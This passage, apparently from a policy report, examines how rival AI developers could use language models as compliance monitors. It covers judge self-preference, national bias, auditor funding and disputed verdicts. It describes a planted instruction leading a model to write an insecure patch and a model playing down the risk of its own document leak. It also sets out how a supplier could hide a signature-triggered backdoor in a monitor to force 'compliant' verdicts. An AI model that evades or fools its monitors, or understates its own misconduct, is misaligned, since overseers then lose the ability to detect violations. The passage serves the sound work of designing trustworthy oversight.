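Most of the damage came from higher ratings for patches that didn't work. In another experiment, an instruction planted in the code led the model to write an insecure patch. The model was five times more likely to approve that patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In one extreme case, an Anthropic model that had leaked confidential documents sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh session, but 0 when asked just after the leak. Letting a model reason at greater length didn't consistently help.

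Naming the patch's author had little effect. In a fresh session, attributing the patch to the same model, to another model or to nobody usually changed the average risk rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the conversation made the patch look like something the model had just done.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections (at least 81% of their ratings on every measure fell on two neighbouring scores). But selections labelled "your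 own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made them, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges.

The two results may be closer than they sound, since a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale and half a point out of ten is 5%. Khullar and colleagues were comparing the half-point shift with a much larger one. Labels may also matter more for stories than for code, where a judge has firmer evidence. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered those for feasibility.

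A and B can avoid most of this bias by starting a new session for every judgement and not mentioning who did the work. They should do the same when the monitor judges its own work. For example, if the monitor writes a set of test requests, a separate session should decide whether the test was adequate.

The companies could easily miss the problem in a trial. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, separation stayed at 0.99, even in the formats where GPT-5 had rated its own patches leniently. A trial on files that somebody else prepared would therefore have made self-monitoring look safe.

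### Models with national leanings

If A and B were the United States and China, each would worry that the monitor was biased toward the other's view of the world. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five Chinese models, five American models and one European model for this kind of bias in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*. A later revision uses mostly 2026 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus.

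Some models tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which can look like a political opinion. To correct for this, the researchers asked every question twice, with the claim reversed the second time. One version, for example, stated that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other stated the opposite. A model that agrees with both versions scores zero, while one with a consistent position keeps its score. Mistral's model agreed with assertions more than any other but turned out to be neutral.

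The researchers asked about seven topics in English and Mandarin, 64 times for each combination, which produced 19,712 responses. They scored each response from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). The developer's country, the language and the topic each explained about 9% of the variation in the scores.

The Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points. A smaller trial in Portuguese found a shift of only 0.12 points, so most of the effect seems specific to Mandarin. The gap between American and Chinese models ranged from 0.14 points on the role of the dollar to 1.50 on Taiwan. The study had only one model from most developers, so it can't show that nationality caused the gap rather than some other difference between the companies.

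An older experiment fits this pattern. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five models that are now well out of date. The language of the question influenced the answers most on simple factual questions, but the model's origin mattered more on East Asian territorial and historical disputes.

A model's political opinions needn't affect its answer to a narrow question. Guey and colleagues collected about 1,500 free-text answers and had an American model classify each one as favouring China, the United States or neither, and by how much. They then repeated this with a Chinese model, and the two gave exactly the same classification 97.9% of the time. Deciding whether a job list contains an untested job seems closer to classifying these answers than to giving an opinion on Taiwan. But two models can agree and both be wrong, and on 150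 deliberately difficult items the American model matched a human's label only 83% of the time.

A's and B's engineers may write their records in different languages, so language could affect the verdict even if both governments accept the model. The monitor could read both the original and a translation, and return "unclear" if the two verdicts differ. The prompt can also affect the verdict. When Salnikov and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time, up from 19%. Both sides therefore have to test the exact prompt the monitor will use.

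### Biases that a supplier has hidden

Swap tests can reveal a bias that affects ordinary cases, but a supplier could build in a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when it sees a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a supplier can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test will find it.

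Their example is a bank that buys a model for approving loans. The supplier keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn a refusal into an approval by changing a few unimportant digits in the application. The bank tests the model on thousands of real applications and finds nothing wrong.

One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, like the one on a chip's attestation. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. The supplier modifies an ordinary model to check whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest of the input. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally.

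A monitor for A and B might contain such a step. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, which would fit in the last two digits of the chip-hour figures for about 80 jobs. If A had the key, it could adjust those digits by trivial amounts and get a "compliant" result for any log. B would have almost no chance of finding this with random tests. Even if the signal were only 64 bits long, a billion random inputs would have about a one in 18 billion chance of triggering it. B also couldn't make a doctored log of its own after seeing one.

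The signature backdoor works with any model and requires only that secure digital signatures exist. But the proof assumes that the tester can only send the model inputs and read its answers. If the model is open, A and B could also examine its weights and might notice the extra step.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result: even a tester who sees the weights and the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The supplier follows the agreed training method exactly but secretly chooses the random numbers it starts from. The proof covers two simple types of network, one of them with a single hidden layer, and assumes certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. It doesn't cover the large language models that A and B would use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later extension to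 some language models, but the extension needs much heavier cryptography, and even the honest version of the model must contain scrambled circuits.

One common way to plant a backdoor is to slip bad examples into the training data, such as logs that contain a secret phrase and carry the label "compliant". An attacker might do this without controlling the training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker uses only such labels, it is possible to work out the signal that triggers the backdoor. The model learned the signal from those examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. Consistent with the proof, in experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the defender could recover any signal that the models could learn.

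The defender still needs full access to the model and enough examples of the signal, which B might never get. Kaneko's proof also does not cover a supplier that edits the weights or chooses the random numbers. So A and B have more to fear from whoever supplies the monitor than from an outsider who contaminates its data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove undetectable backdoors from some models. It compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

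They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a scale from 0 to 99 that wraps around like a clock, but it answers a random 15% of questions wrongly. A user who wants 7 + 5 could pick a random number, say 38, and have the program calculate 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which wraps around to 67. The program then adds 45 and 67 to get 12. Each step uses random numbers, so the program hardly ever has to answer 7 + 5 itself, and a fault there rarely matters. One attempt takes three steps and is right at least 55% of the time. After many attempts with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

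The 2024 paper extends the idea to models that may contain a backdoor. The method needs no access to a model's weights and makes no assumption about how the supplier built it. But it works only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a weighted sum, a polynomial or a short decision tree. A and B could write an ordinary program for most rules that simple. They need a language model for questions like whether two jobs belong to one project, and nobody has shown that the answers to that question follow such a pattern.

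The 2022 paper suggests other defences, each with a weakness. A and B could generate the random numbers for the training together and require proof that the supplier used them, but the proof takes far more computing than the training. They could train the model a little further to try to disrupt a backdoor, but the signature version can survive this. They could also add random noise to the inputs, which works only if the noise is larger than the signal.

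One practical way to apply the last idea is to leave little room for a signal. If a program rounds every chip-hour figure to the nearest thousand before it reaches the monitor, A can no longer hide a signature in the last two digits. The job list already uses fixed categories, which keep signals out of free text, and the companies can also put the jobs in a standard order. A could still encode a signal in other details, such as the number of jobs, but it would have to change its records in more noticeable ways. B could also insist on a second monitor from a supplier with no connection to A.

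### Panels with a monitor for each side

With two monitors, the companies need a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant cases, and the monitors make their mistakes independently. If an alarm from either one counts, the panel misses a violation only when both do:

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

But a compliant company now has to satisfy both monitors, so the false alarm rate rises to:

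1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

The companies could instead require both monitors to raise the alarm, or add a third monitor and require two of the three to do so. The table starts from B's usual 30% doubt about A, and its last column assumes one report a month.

| Rule | Violations missed | False alarms | B's doubt after a clean report | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% | 4% | 46% |
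| Either of two alarms | 1% | 9.75% | 0.5% | 71% |
| Both of two alarm | 19% | 0.25% | 8% | 3% |
| Two of three alarm | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1% | 8% |

If the monitors are honest, requiring alarms from two of three is the best compromise. It misses fewer violations and makes fewer false accusations than a single monitor. Acting on an alarm from either of two monitors catches more violations, but a company that never breaks the deal would probably face at least one accusation a year.

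The choice matters more if the monitors are captured. Suppose A's monitor always clears A, B's monitor always accuses A, or both. Any monitor on the panel that isn't captured has the same error rates as before.

| Rule | One monitor always clears | One monitor always accuses | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two alarms | Misses 10%, false alarms 5% | Always alarms | Always alarms |
| Both of two alarm | Never alarms | Misses 10%, false alarms 5% | Never alarms |
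| Two of three alarm | Misses 19%, false alarms 0.25% | Misses 1%, false alarms 9.75% | Misses 10%, false alarms 5% |

With two monitors, B can always get a "violation" if one alarm is enough, and A can always prevent one if both monitors have to alarm. On a panel of three, the two captured monitors cancel out and the honest one decides. The panel is then as good as its third member, so A and B would have to put most of their effort into agreeing on that one. The panel fails completely if A captures two of the three.

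A backdoor could make A's monitor behave neutrally in every test but clear everything when A sends the signal. If the other two monitors are neutral, the panel would still catch 81% of the violations that A tried to hide this way.

The companies could also require more monitors to agree when the consequence is more serious. An alarm from any one monitor could lead to a quick check of the job it identified, while a formal finding of "violation" could require alarms from two. Every alarm from B's monitor would still be checked, but that monitor's alarm alone wouldn't be enough for a finding against A.

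### When monitors make the same mistakes

The figures for honest panels assume that the monitors make mistakes independently. Models often share much of their training text, so a disguise that gets a violation past one monitor may get it past the others. Suppose half of each monitor's misses are violations that every monitor would miss. Each monitor still misses 10% of violations overall, but the "either alarms" rule misses 5.3% instead of 1%.

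| Share of each monitor's misses that all monitors share | Missed if either of two alarms | Missed if two of three alarm | Missed if both of two alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.8% | 19% |
| A quarter | 3.1% | 4.1% | 16.9% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

More monitors would hardly help. In the row for half, 5% of violations get past every monitor, so even a panel of 100 would miss them. Monitors can also share false alarms. An innocent but unusual job could lead the whole panel to flag A for a violation, and B might treat three matching verdicts as strong confirmation even though they all came from the same mistake.

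Statisticians often describe this by asking how many independent votes a panel is worth. If there are n monitors and the average correlation between their errors is r, a common approximation is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Awuni and colleagues cite *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli on correlated errors in panels of AI judges. By this formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent votes if their errors have a correlation of about 0.44. At the same correlation, three judges are equivalent to about 1.6 votes.

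Choosing monitors from different families should reduce the overlap and stops one family from dominating the panel. When Awuni and colleagues put a model from one of the two competing families on the panel, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. But variety can also reduce accuracy. *JudgeMoE* (2026) selected two Gemma models and one Qwen model from a pool of six small models, and this panel performed better than one forced to use three different families. A and B might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate panel if both are more willing to believe it, but they should check how much accuracy they are giving up.

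They can also measure directly how often two monitors miss the same violations. Suppose they plant 1,000 violations in trial logs and each monitor misses 100. If the monitors' errors are independent, both should miss about ten of the same violations. If both miss the same 53, about half of each monitor's misses are shared. The planted violations should include some disguised as well as A's and B's engineers can manage, because easy cases would make the monitors look more independent than they are.

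## Who appoints, pays and certifies monitors

If each side has captured one monitor on a panel of three, the third monitor decides every case. A and B therefore have to agree on who chooses that monitor, who pays for it and who certifies that it is fit for the job. Election observers have fairly strict rules about payment but have never appointed anyone to enforce them.

### The observers' rules on money

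Article 6 of the Declaration of Principles, as reproduced by ACE Project, bars anyone from an election observation mission whose political, economic or other interests would interfere with accurate and impartial work. A mission should not accept money or infrastructural support from the government whose election it observes. It should also be prepared to name its funders, but only "upon appropriate and reasonable requests".

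An election observation mission that refuses the host's money may still depend on another funder. According to ACE Project, the political scientist Judith Kelley counts donor governments' policy priorities among the biases that affect observers' verdicts. In the two-developer example, a monitor could comply with a similar funding rule by taking nothing from A, yet accept a grant from A's largest investor, and B would be right to object. Some observer groups have also started advising election authorities as money for observation has become scarcer. A group that helped an election commission buy its equipment can't neutrally assess that commission later, and an AI evaluator that sells safety advice to A would have the same problem auditing A.

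Any intergovernmental or international non-governmental organisation can endorse the Declaration. An endorser that departs from a rule promises to explain why in public and to answer appropriate questions from the other endorsers. There is no vetting, no trial period and no check on the quality of an endorser's work, so an endorsement provides little evidence that a group keeps its promises.

Observers are also not allowed to certify voting technology. The Council of Europe has published guidelines that would open every step of certification to accredited observers, but ACE Project notes that they are neither binding nor universal, and each country decides whether to involve a certifying body. Authorities often buy from foreign companies because nobody in the country has the expertise, and the public may know little about how the vendor pays its staff or designs its product. In the United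 States, voting machine manufacturers pay the federally accredited laboratories that test their machines.

### Monitors that always approve

A government that expects criticism can look for friendlier election observers. *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration* (Cottiero, 2024) defines low-quality monitors as groups that lack either the willingness or the capacity to detect and report fraud. These groups, which researchers also call "zombie" or "shadow" monitors, reliably approve flawed elections. Some are captured, and others send a handful of people for a few days around the vote and miss subtle fraud.

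Regional organisations led by authoritarian governments have sent more and more low-quality monitors to their members' elections since the early 2000s, while the number of observers from groups with high standards has levelled off. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 working paper by Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather, which found that low-quality monitors are especially likely to turn up in countries that have ties to Russia and belong to authoritarian intergovernmental organisations.

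Governments have a good reason to arrange for election observers to disagree, because conflicting verdicts tend to reduce protest. Azerbaijan, for example, hosted a small number of Western organisations in 1998 and 2000, began inviting groups such as the Russian-led Commonwealth of Independent States in 2003, and had more than 20 observer groups at its 2013 election. Morrison and colleagues estimate that when at least one mission has criticised an election, another has contradicted it 46% of the time since 1990 and 55% of the time since 2000.

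Vetting the Declaration's endorsers would not have stopped most of this, because vetting can't exclude groups that never apply for endorsement. Morgenbesser, in *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms*, defines shadow groups partly by their staying outside the Declaration. One of his examples is Rwanda's 2017 election, which Paul Kagame won with 98.79% of the vote and which three African regional bodies declared free and fair. Vetting also helps only if voters know about it and care, and many can't tell the groups apart. Low-quality observers often copy the professionals' appearance, and some bring former politicians from established democracies. Cottiero also cites a survey in which Tunisians found observers from the Arab League more credible than those from the European Union, although researchers consider the EU's methods more rigorous.

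E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* criticises much of this research for assuming a simple split between professional Western-style election observers and biased ones from the Commonwealth of Independent States. Morrison and colleagues accept that well-known Western groups have biases too, and note that European Parliament delegations have given superficial, friendly reviews of some post-Soviet elections. It seems safer to judge a monitor by its record than by its sponsor's reputation.

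The supply of friendly observers is still growing. Russian Election Monitor, which campaigns against biased observer groups, reports in *Kremlin’s new fake electoral observation ecosystem* (2026) that a conference in Moscow set up an international association of election experts in April 2026. It says the association has 80 members and that several of its eight board members already appear in a database of biased observers. The database lists more than 500 people and is maintained by the European Platform for Democratic Elections, an NGO.

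Some governments and associations have gone further than naming people. The United States sanctioned the people behind AFRIC, a Russian-linked group that observed elections in Africa, and the group dissolved. The Association of European Election Officials dissolved itself after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it had no other way to remove Russia and Belarus. An association of AI evaluators should therefore write its expulsion rule in advance.

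AI companies could easily sponsor low-quality monitors with neutral names and respectable advisers. But these would be easier to expose than bad election observers, because B can plant violations in a set of trial logs to see whether the monitor catches them, while nobody can stage a rigged election to test observers. If its mistakes are independent, a monitor that misses 10% of violations would miss three out of three planted ones only about once in 1,000 attempts.

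### Who inspects under arms control treaties

States that distrust each other have mostly sent their own inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed Uppsala University's data on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more parties, an institution did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases.

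*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) used the same data but counted 31 agreements. It found that the states inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms. Among the multilateral mechanisms, 53% used the parties' own inspectors, 26% used a body that the treaty created, and 21% used an existing outside body.

These counts suggest that large groups find mutual inspection unwieldy, but they record what states agreed to and don't show which kind of inspector worked better. A shared inspectorate's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. A and B could reasonably start by inspecting each other and move to a shared monitor if more developers joined.

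Institutions also handled 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, in which a party demands a check on a suspected violation, though they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that formal challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron, because no state wants to make the accusation. They propose that an AI treaty trigger inspections automatically when its monitors detect unusual computing activity. For A and B, an equivalent rule would require an inspection after too many unexplained chip-hours, whether or not B asks for one.

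An AI inspectorate would have trouble hiring because AI developers pay much more than existing inspectorates do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control inspectorates could recruit from fields with few private employers, but an AI inspectorate would compete with the industry for the same people. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses experienced staff because it limits service to seven years.

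The pay gap threatens inspectors' independence as well as recruitment. An inspector who could quadruple their salary by moving to A has a reason to stay on good terms with A, even if A never mentions a job.

### Four levels of assurance and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the leading AI companies, with stricter independence rules for more ambitious claims. The table gives their four levels and rough cost estimates.

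| Level | Time and access | What can still get past the auditor | Added safeguards for independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly through the model's programming interface | Any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and samples of training logs | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, varied income, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
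| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties | Payment from someone other than the company | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several independently selected teams | Possibly several million dollars a year |

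In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They guessed that the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. METR's 11 weeks of work on Anthropic's internal data lasted as long as a level-two audit and involved some of the same access, but covered a much narrower question.

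The deal between A and B needs more than that. A level-two auditor can't rule out a hidden training run, which is what B fears most. A level-three auditor could, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on one when the stakes were very high.

The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which is a harder problem than the cost of the audit. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so cost is probably not the main obstacle.

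### Reducing the auditor's dependence

A basic rule is that an auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support this rule but consider it insufficient, because the auditor may still want to be hired again. Suppose A pays its auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor thinks a finding of "violation" would cut its chance of getting next year's contract from 90% to 40%. That finding would cost the auditor an expected $500,000, even if its fee is fixed. A non-profit that charges nothing has a similar worry, because it needs A's cooperation to access A's next model.

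Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties in public registers, and that standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Lead auditors would hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and the rest of the team would disclose theirs. Audit firms would keep their consulting work strictly separate. People moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would first have to wait out a cooling-off period.

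Some of these are hard to apply in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies that would need auditing. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work but not lead an audit. Other professions start to worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. With clients that all paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay under 15% and at least 11 to stay under 10%, and there may not be that many leading AI developers willing to hire it.

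The more fundamental remedy is to have someone else pay. Insurers might, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care mostly about ordinary, insurable losses, so they may have little reason to pay for a search for secret training runs. A regulator could instead run a common fund, business customers could contribute, or the industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not recommend a particular one, but they wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

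More simply, A and B could each put half of several years' fees into an account that neither can touch, and appoint the monitor's operator for a single fixed term. The operator would then have no contract renewal to seek. But A and B would both have to agree to dismiss an incompetent operator, and the company that benefited from the operator's mistakes might refuse.

Someone also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To prevent capture, several governments could appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

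Rivalry between states can obstruct the inspection of auditors. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the accounting board from fully inspecting accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though those firms audited companies listed in New York. China allowed full inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. An auditor of AI auditors would need similar leverage, or a treaty guaranteeing access.

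### The FrontierMath dispute

Secret funding can damage trust even if nobody interferes with the results. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the project. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions.

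In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained publicly that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

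When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own test and had used an earlier set of problems. An OpenAI employee also explained that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The gap between Epoch's score and OpenAI's therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could not easily rule that out.

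A rule like the observers', under which funders' names are disclosed on request, would have helped little here, because the mathematicians had no particular reason to ask about OpenAI and the contract would have prevented an answer. A and B should require the monitor's operator to publish its funders along with its method, and should void any contract that keeps a funder secret. They should also withhold test questions from whoever pays for them until the test is over.

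### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, and its audit requirement begins in 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign a report that lists the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

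This test leaves some large gaps. The company chooses its own auditor and can drop one it dislikes. The audit provision has no cooling-off period, and it requires "demonstrated competence" without creating a body to accredit auditors. The audit mainly covers whether the company published and followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for the law firm's clients, notes that California and New York require no such audit. The guide predicts that few auditors will qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

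The European Union's approach is voluntary in form. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. Brundage and colleagues explain that a company that complies with the code is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

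The code's independence test is broader than the one in Illinois. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company or its associates, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies are supposed to protect that freedom. A strict reading of "financial dependence" might exclude an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer, although the Illinois test would probably allow such an evaluator.

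Neither set of rules would satisfy B, because both let A choose its own auditor. American employers and unions often choose an arbitrator by striking names from a list, and A and B could do the same. With five candidates, each company strikes two and the remaining one gets the job. This works well against known bias but badly against hidden bias. Suppose A has secretly captured one of the five. If A strikes two honest candidates and B then strikes two of the remaining three at random, the captured candidate has a one in three chance of being chosen. A random draw from all five would have reduced that chance to one in five. B should therefore strike the candidates it has reason to distrust, then insist on a lottery among the rest.

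### Where the monitor's model comes from

The Illinois and EU tests apply to the auditor and don't mention any AI model it might use. An auditor with no shares in A and no money from A could still do all its analysis with A's model on A's servers. The EU's ban on operational dependence might cover this, but the Illinois ban on financial interests probably wouldn't.

The monitor may be biased towards A, and running it on A's servers adds other risks. A could see every question the auditor asks, update the model halfway through the audit, or cut off access, as Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in 2025. Running a copy that the parties have agreed on in a secure enclave would prevent most of this, but A could still have hidden a flaw in the model before handing it over.

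| Source of the model | Who could have hidden a flaw in it | Can both companies inspect it? | Who could withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitored company, A | A | Only if A shares the weights | A, unless an agreed copy is already in place |
| The rival, B | B | Only if B shares the weights | B, unless an agreed copy is already in place |
| An open model from another developer | That developer | Yes | Nobody, once both have a copy |
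| A publicly built model | The government or its contractors | Yes, if the builders publish it | Nobody, if both have a copy |

B's model has the opposite conflict of interest from A's. B would readily trust its findings, but outsiders should be sceptical of any violation it flagged, and A would refuse to let its logs pass through B's servers. B's model would be much better suited to B's own seat on a panel than to the neutral seat.

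An open model is the most practical choice for the neutral monitor because both companies can freeze a copy, examine the weights and run it on machines they have agreed on. But few companies can train a strong model, so its developer may well compete with A and B, or may join their deal later and become a monitored party itself. Open models also tend to be weaker than the best private ones, and A can use its own copy to search for wording that fools the monitor. A weaker model may still be good enough for a narrow job like matching training runs to test records. A and B can measure its error rate on that job and decide whether it is acceptable.

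A public body could build a model that has no commercial stake in the outcome. In 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a similar public project, Apertus, a general-purpose language model with open weights, training data and code. Apertus was well behind the leading models, and a public body that wanted to match them would have to compete for the same expensive engineers that an AI inspectorate needs. Public funding also doesn't make a model neutral between states. The Chinese government would be no more willing to accept a model built by the US government than one built by an American company. The two governments could train one together, with each side checking the data and supplying part of the randomness, but that seems worth the cost only for an agreement as serious as an arms control treaty. For two companies, adapting an open model would be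 much cheaper.

Whichever model A and B choose, neither its supplier nor the monitor's operator should certify it. The operator would be reluctant to admit later that it had approved a faulty tool. A and B could hire a separate laboratory from their joint account and each give it a set of secret test cases. The certificate should cover one exact combination of model file, prompt and task, identified by its fingerprint, and should lapse when any of them changes. A general certificate for "an AI monitor" would be almost useless, because the same model could be accurate on job lists and very poor at judging whether a safety test was adequate.

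## What happens when a verdict is disputed

Even a certified monitor with no financial ties to either company will make mistakes. Suppose it misses 10% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of compliant cases, and A breaks the deal in 5% of months. Over 2,000 monthly reports, it would make 90 correct accusations and 95 false ones. More than half of its accusations would be wrong, so A and B should agree in advance on how to handle accusations that A denies. In Bolivia in 2019, a flawed analysis by election observers helped bring down a president months before outsiders could check the code behind it.

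### Bolivia's paused count

Evo Morales, Bolivia's left-wing president, sought a fourth term in October 2019. Voters had rejected his proposal to abolish term limits in a 2016 referendum, but the country's highest court let him run anyway. He was clearly ahead of his main rival, Carlos Mesa, but to avoid a runoff he needed either a majority or at least 40% of the vote with a 10-point lead.

Bolivia runs a fast preliminary count on election night. At each voting table, citizens chosen by lot count the paper ballots and fill in a tally sheet. An operator photographs the sheet, types in the totals and sends both through a phone app. Staff at a central office retype the totals from the photograph, and the sheet enters the count if the two sets of figures match. A slower official count uses the paper sheets.

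At about 7:50 p.m. on election night, with roughly 84% of the sheets counted, Bolivia's electoral authority announced that Morales led by 7.87 points, which would have meant a runoff. It then published no updates for almost 24 hours, after which it reported a lead of 10.15 points. At the time, the gap in reporting looked like a cover for tampering. Prosecutors concluded years later that a series of technical errors had caused it, according to *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024).

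The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, described a "drastic and hard-to-explain change" in the trend in a statement on 21 October, the day after the vote. Protests broke out across the country. On 10 November the OAS published preliminary audit findings, which included the suspicious trend along with several other concerns. Morales agreed to a new election that afternoon. Hours later the heads of the armed forces and police asked him to resign, and he left for Mexico. Within a week, security forces had killed 20 of his supporters in two incidents. His former economy minister, Luis Arce, won the repeat election in October 2020 with 55.1% of the vote.

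The OAS was one of several causes of the crisis. The country was polarised and many people thought Morales had no right to run, but his opponents repeatedly cited OAS statements when they called for him to go.

### What the reanalysis found

*Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) gives an ordinary explanation for the late shift towards Morales. The people counting each table's ballots came from among its voters. Counting tended to take slightly longer where people had less schooling, and voters with less schooling tended to favour Morales. Most tables reported within a few hours, so at the busiest time a ten-minute delay moved a table from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the reporting order. The trend was much flatter after adjusting for education, region and how rural an area was.

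The pause could also create a jump without anyone changing a vote, because staff picked sheets at random from those waiting. Suppose there are 100 sheets, and a candidate's share climbs steadily from 10% on the first to 60% on the last. If staff process the first 50 in order and the rest at random, the share jumps from about 35% on the 50th sheet to an average of about 48% on the remaining sheets.

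The final OAS report, in December 2019, claimed to find a "massive and unexplainable surge" at a different point, after 95% of the preliminary count. Idrobo and colleagues traced this to how the OAS's analyst had drawn the trend line. He had averaged the results of neighbouring tables separately on each side of the 95% mark, so a table right at the mark was averaged only with tables on its own side. When the vote share is rising, this makes the average just before the mark too low and the average just after it too high. If the share rises by one point for every 1% of the count, and each average at the edge covers the nearest 4%, the line will show a four-point jump that isn't in the data.

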